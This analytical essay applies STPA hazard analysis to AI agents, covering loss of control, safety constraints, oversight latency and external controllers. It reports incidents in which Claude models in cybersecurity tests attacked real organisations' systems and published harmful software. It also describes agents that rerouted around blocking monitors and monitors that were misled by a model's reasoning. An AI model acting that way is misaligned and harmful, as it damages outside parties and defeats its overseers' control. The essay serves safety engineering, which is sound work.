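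These hazards are valid even though they describe the company's normal operation. An aircraft has to fly to be useful, so being in flight isn't a hazard, but the company could slow its agents down or give reviewers the raw logs. The hazards therefore imply that the company routinely works in states it should avoid. The drawback is that the company can't use H-3 to tell an unusually dangerous day from an ordinary one.

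The links between hazards and losses also give a team little help in deciding which hazard to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues mark 37 of the 48 possible links between their eight hazards and six losses, which is a natural result of thinking in worst cases. They seem to have overlooked the link between H-5 and the loss of human control over the company's code, since elsewhere in the study they cite H-5 when explaining how a sudden change of model could contribute to loss of control.

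### Is loss of control a hazard or a loss?

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This reads like a hazard, since the harm has not yet happened. But they also list loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code as a loss.

If loss of control is a hazard, the analyst has to say what damage could follow, and the company needs a plan for regaining control before that damage occurs. Treating it as a loss means that it is bad in itself, even if the AI never damages anything, and that the hazards must come before it. H-8 then overlaps with the loss it leads to, because a company that can't safely shut down its AI has already lost much of its control over it.

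Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, report that some people consider losing control of an AI a psychological harm, whatever happens next, but that researchers more commonly say it leads to a hazardous state. Their own framework mainly treats loss of control as a cause, in that a system stops meeting its safety constraints because somebody or something has lost control of it. Their general table gives the hazard in every row as "System safety constraint X not met". Analysts derive constraints from hazards, so this entry is a placeholder until someone names the state that X is supposed to prevent.

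The worked example is an AI agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an "unidentified bombing threat". The example doesn't list loss of control as a loss or a hazard. In one scenario, the agent discovers better signs of a bomb plot than the keywords its overseers chose, and starts to ignore the keywords. When the overseers correct it, the agency becomes more likely to miss a bomb.

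Counting loss of control as a hazard rather than a loss better explains why the agency should worry. On this view, the agent was useful that day, but its overseers could not rely on it to obey the next correction, which might matter more. Counting it as a loss would mean that something bad had happened before the correction, even though the agent was catching more threats.

For a coding agent, too, "hazard" fits Carlucci and colleagues' definition, because the definition refers to the time left to prevent harm. They note that other researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight. Losing oversight permanently is easier to count as a loss, since nobody can recover from it and many people would find it unacceptable in itself. An analyst could list both, as long as they have different names.

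### When analysts produce different lists

Many of these verdicts are debatable, and another analyst might draw the boundaries elsewhere and find other hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as a standard property of qualitative safety methods and say that STPA is designed to make such judgements "auditable rather than to eliminate them". Readers who disagree with H-3, for example, can see which losses it is linked to and argue about it. Rismani and colleagues are more worried, and warn that analysts can leave out social elements as freely as they can include them, which can weaken an analysis "in less careful hands".

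The losses linked to a hazard can change even when the same person leads the analysis. Rismani led the text-to-image analysis in both the 2023 comparison and PHASE, using the same six losses. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues linked harmful content in the training data to accessibility, quality and reputation. PHASE replaces quality with diversity. For a dataset that lacks diversity, PHASE drops the link to efficiency and adds one to creativity.

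These changes are small, and a reader can find them only because both versions are written down, which supports the reply from Carlucci and colleagues. But the PHASE tables mark each link only as true or false. An auditor can see that the judgement about quality changed, but would need a written reason to tell whether it was a correction or a mistake.

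## How does a hazard become a constraint on an AI system?

Carlucci and colleagues wrote three safety constraints for each of their eight hazards. For a company, checking whether it meets a constraint is harder than inverting a hazard to write one, and making an AI model comply with the constraint is harder still.

### Prevent, detect, recover

Their hazard H-4 is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Slightly shortened, its constraints are:

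- SC-4a: Safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times.
- SC-4b: If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this and either upgrade them or restrict the model to what they can cover.
- SC-4c: If losses have occurred, the system must halt the model, audit its actions and repair the harm. The model must stay off until the company has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it has demonstrated.

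SC-4a and SC-4b follow the Handbook's two templates. SC-4c, which Carlucci and colleagues call an "informal third type", applies after a loss and covers repair and the conditions for switching the model back on. This type of constraint suits software better than aircraft, since a company can often restore deleted code but can't undo a plane crash.

The weak point of SC-4a is the word "match", because safeguards and capabilities have no common scale. A company can still test one against the other by telling the model to get a harmful change past the monitors and counting how often it succeeds. Developers already run tests of this kind, according to the public documents the study draws on. The constraint could then be that the model succeeds in no more than a stated share of attempts, which somebody would have to choose. This test measures the model's capability only relative to the safeguards,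 but that is enough for the constraint.

Such a test works only if the model performs as well as it can. SC-4a refers to "actual" capabilities, but a test can reveal only the "demonstrated" ones that SC-4c refers to. The first test of a new model also has to take place before anyone knows which safeguards the model needs, so a company can't calibrate them in advance. It can, however, run early tests under much stricter conditions than it expects to need.

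SC-4b is easier to apply if the company knows when to suspect a mismatch. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can suddenly change an agent's behaviour while the monitors stay tuned to the old model. A company could treat every upgrade as a mismatch until it has repeated the tests. But someone must also have the authority to restrict the model. In developers' published frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to allow temporary use of a model before its full audit, but none with authority to restrict its use. Companies may have assigned that authority internally, but if they haven't, nobody is responsible for carrying out SC-4b.

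### How long do the overseers have?

For H-6, in which the AI works too fast for its overseers, the constraint SC-6a requires the "detection and intervention latency" of oversight to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". Latency is a time and velocity is a rate, so neither can be shorter than the other. A version that engineers could check is:

Detection time + intervention time < time until the effect cannot be undone

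Carlucci and colleagues take their 30-minute figure for human review from OpenAI's account of its own monitoring. The 30 minutes start when the agent's session ends, so an action early in a long session waits much longer than that for review.

In a security test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a Claude model took 1,881 actions in a single run. Runs in that group lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gives a realistic rate of one to three actions a minute. At two actions a minute in a ten-hour session, a mistake in the first minute reaches a reviewer after ten and a half hours, by which time the agent has taken about 1,200 more actions. If the 30 minutes ran from the mistake instead of the end of the session, the agent would have taken only 60.

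This is only the detection time. The reviewer still has to decide what to do and do it, and Carlucci and colleagues describe scenarios in which a slow approval procedure makes the command to shut down an agent come too late to be useful.

Whether ten and a half hours is too long depends on the action. It is fine for draft code that nobody will use until next week. If the agent deletes a file that has no backup, the time on the right-hand side is zero. Review after the fact cannot satisfy the constraint in that case, so something has to block the deletion before it happens.

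SC-6b treats slowing the agent down and holding back its outputs as alternatives, but only holding back outputs can satisfy the restated constraint. A slower agent does less before a reviewer looks, but each deletion is just as final. Holding outputs until someone has checked them delays their effects.

### A test connected to the real internet

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show the full path from cause to constraint. Anthropic's accounts do not use STPA's terms, so the classification below is not the company's.

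An outside partner built security tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January.

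| Part of the chain | In these incidents |
|---|---|
| Causes | Anthropic and its partner misunderstood each other about internet access; nobody caught the open connection before the runs; the prompts set no limits on where to search; the models' reasoning explained away signs that the systems were real |
| Hazard | A model with instructions to attack, and without its usual safeguards, can act on systems outside the exercise |
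| Worst-case environment | A real company shares the fictional target's name, and its systems are easy to enter |
| Losses | Outside organisations lose control of passwords and private data, and one loses records |
| Constraint | A model in such a test must not be able to act on systems outside the exercise |

The misconfiguration is only one way into the dangerous state, so it is not itself the hazard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which a Claude model also took unauthorised actions, but this time the institute had given it internet access on purpose. A team guarding only against misconfiguration would have missed that case.

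The hazard and the constraint also stayed the same when Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how far the models behave as their developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, which adds to the causes in the table.

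The constraint in the table is the preventive one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes measures that would help to meet it. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Some tests need the internet, and those depend on a constraint of the second kind. If the model can reach outside systems, something must detect and stop any attempt to affect them before it succeeds. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspect ones. It blocks suspect actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. As long as the classifier recognises the action, detection and intervention both finish before the action has any effect.

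A review after the session would have come too late. In one run, the model published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. The run continued for more than 400 actions after that, which would take over two hours even at three actions a minute.

A recovery constraint would require the company to find every affected run, tell the owners of the systems and help them repair the damage. Anthropic contacted or tried to contact the first three organisations within four days of starting its review. But it started that review only in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and it found the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened.

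### A constraint the model may not obey

Nobody can yet build a constraint into a learned model as reliably as railway engineers built one into the weighted signal arm. Developers can train or instruct the model to comply, but both only make compliance more likely.

Anthropic tested how reliably the model followed one instruction by replaying parts of the run that produced the harmful software and inserting a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Such an instruction is a poor way to enforce a constraint over a run of 1,881 actions, because the model follows it less reliably after a few more turns.

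Senczyszyn and colleagues had the same problem with their drone, and their method, RL-STPA, deals with it by testing. They required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles (SC-1) and, if it came closer, required the system to detect this and act to prevent a collision (SC-2). The drone's controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements, so a control diagram can show little of how it works inside. They therefore divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. After training the drone on the whole mission in simulation, they tested it on one phase at a time while making conditions worse.

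The published results cover obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

It was 90% with three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from these results that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with obstacles of the same size and wind up to 4.5 metres per second.

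The paper's own constraints don't support this. The drone broke SC-1 even in still air with one tree, where every run counted as a success because the drone got past without a collision. The success rate measures how often the drone avoided the loss, but SC-1 is about avoiding the hazard. The paper reports no separate test of SC-2. Twenty runs is also a very small sample, since a drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all twenty without a failure.

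Their remedy was to train the drone further in stronger wind and to penalise it for flying too close to obstacles. They have not published the results. A penalty isn't a constraint in STPA's sense, because a program that maximises its score will still fly too close to an obstacle whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. They acknowledge that RL-STPA can't give formal guarantees for a network like the drone's.

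The wind limit is more promising because an operator can measure the wind and keep the drone on the ground, whatever the network has learned. However, the limit needs better evidence to support it.

### Controllers outside the model

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) make a general case for this approach in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They treat the model as an unreliable component and ask how the rest of the system can compensate. A controller outside the model can prevent a hazard, make it less likely, or reduce the chance or severity of a resulting loss. The controller can be a filter, a warning, a trained employee or a regulation. For example, a model that invents facts may be tolerable if something else catches the errors or warns the user.

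Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. One proposed controller was a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they analysed the dashboard, they noticed that nobody was required to look at it, so they added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a person to check in with the operator each month. This is a good reason to analyse controllers as carefully as the model.

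The example also shows how a badly worded hazard produces a badly worded constraint. One of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard". Inverting it gives "the system must have a dashboard", which names a solution rather than a condition. Hong and colleagues worked out controllers for three hazards, but they didn't include the chatbot recommending trails during hazardous conditions, which is the hazard most likely to get somebody killed.

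*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of STPA into rules that a separate program can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using tools that list events, change them and send emails. The user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues what the appointment is for.

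They start with what people value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. These losses lead to two requirements: emails must not contain private information unless the user agrees, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about any change. A program can't check a word like "promptly", so they write stricter rules:

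- Event details are private to the people attending, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the next step must be one email to every attendee.

The first rule restricts where data can flow, and the second restricts the order of tool calls. A separate program would check each call before it runs and block it, allow it, require a further call or ask the user. This requires every tool to label its data, for example as private or public. Doshi and colleagues propose adding such labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools.

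The researchers tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. It found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still create events, move them and email people. The proof applies only to this simplified model, and the program that would intercept real tool calls is only planned.

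The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a tool wrongly marks the appointment's title as public, the email goes out. A tool can label data "unsure", and the user then has to confirm, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who see too many such requests stop reading them. The researchers limit their approach to agents with a narrow task, since precise rules are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything. The coding agent studied by Carlucci and colleagues is much closer to a general-purpose agent.

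*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that rules derived from STPA require analysts to list the hazards when they design the system. Its alternative checks each proposed action against a policy and the current state of the system before carrying it out. Checking the current state helps when conditions change, but someone still has to write the policy and foresee what it should forbid.

Even a good rule may cover too little of what an agent does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that programs that monitor agents as they run offer the best mix of practicality and demonstrated safety, but that their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. It also describes agents that found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first. A controller outside the model still depends on the model if the model supplies the controller's evidence. Anthropic tried new monitors that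 read a model's written reasoning, but they missed the run that had published the harmful software because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

### When no single output breaks the rule

Outside enforcement works best when a program can detect a violation from a single action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. One hazard in the analysis is that the tool emails a report while errors remain unresolved. A gate in the software can prevent this every time, because it only has to check whether the list of errors is empty.

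A constraint against unfairness is easier to write than to check. Hong and colleagues count discriminatory service as a loss. For software that shortlists job applicants, the matching constraint is that it must not put equally qualified people at a disadvantage because of their race. A single rejection rarely shows whether the software has broken this constraint. A rule can stop the software from reading an applicant's race, but an address or a school may carry much of the same information.

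An auditor can look for a pattern over many decisions, but this takes time. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of one group and 25% of another, equally qualified group. With the usual statistical thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the auditor needs about 1,250 applicants from each group. By then, hundreds of people in the second group have received rejections and the employer has probably filled the jobs. As with the coding agent, the harm becomes hard to undo before it is detected.

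The employer can run the software on old applications before using it on new ones, so that the auditor finds the gap sooner, before anyone loses a job. It can also have a person review the rejections and let applicants appeal, which makes the loss less likely or less severe but doesn't detect the unfairness itself. These controllers outside the model are worth having. But future applicants may differ from past ones, so the test on old applications may miss a gap, and somebody still has to decide how large a gap the constraint allows.
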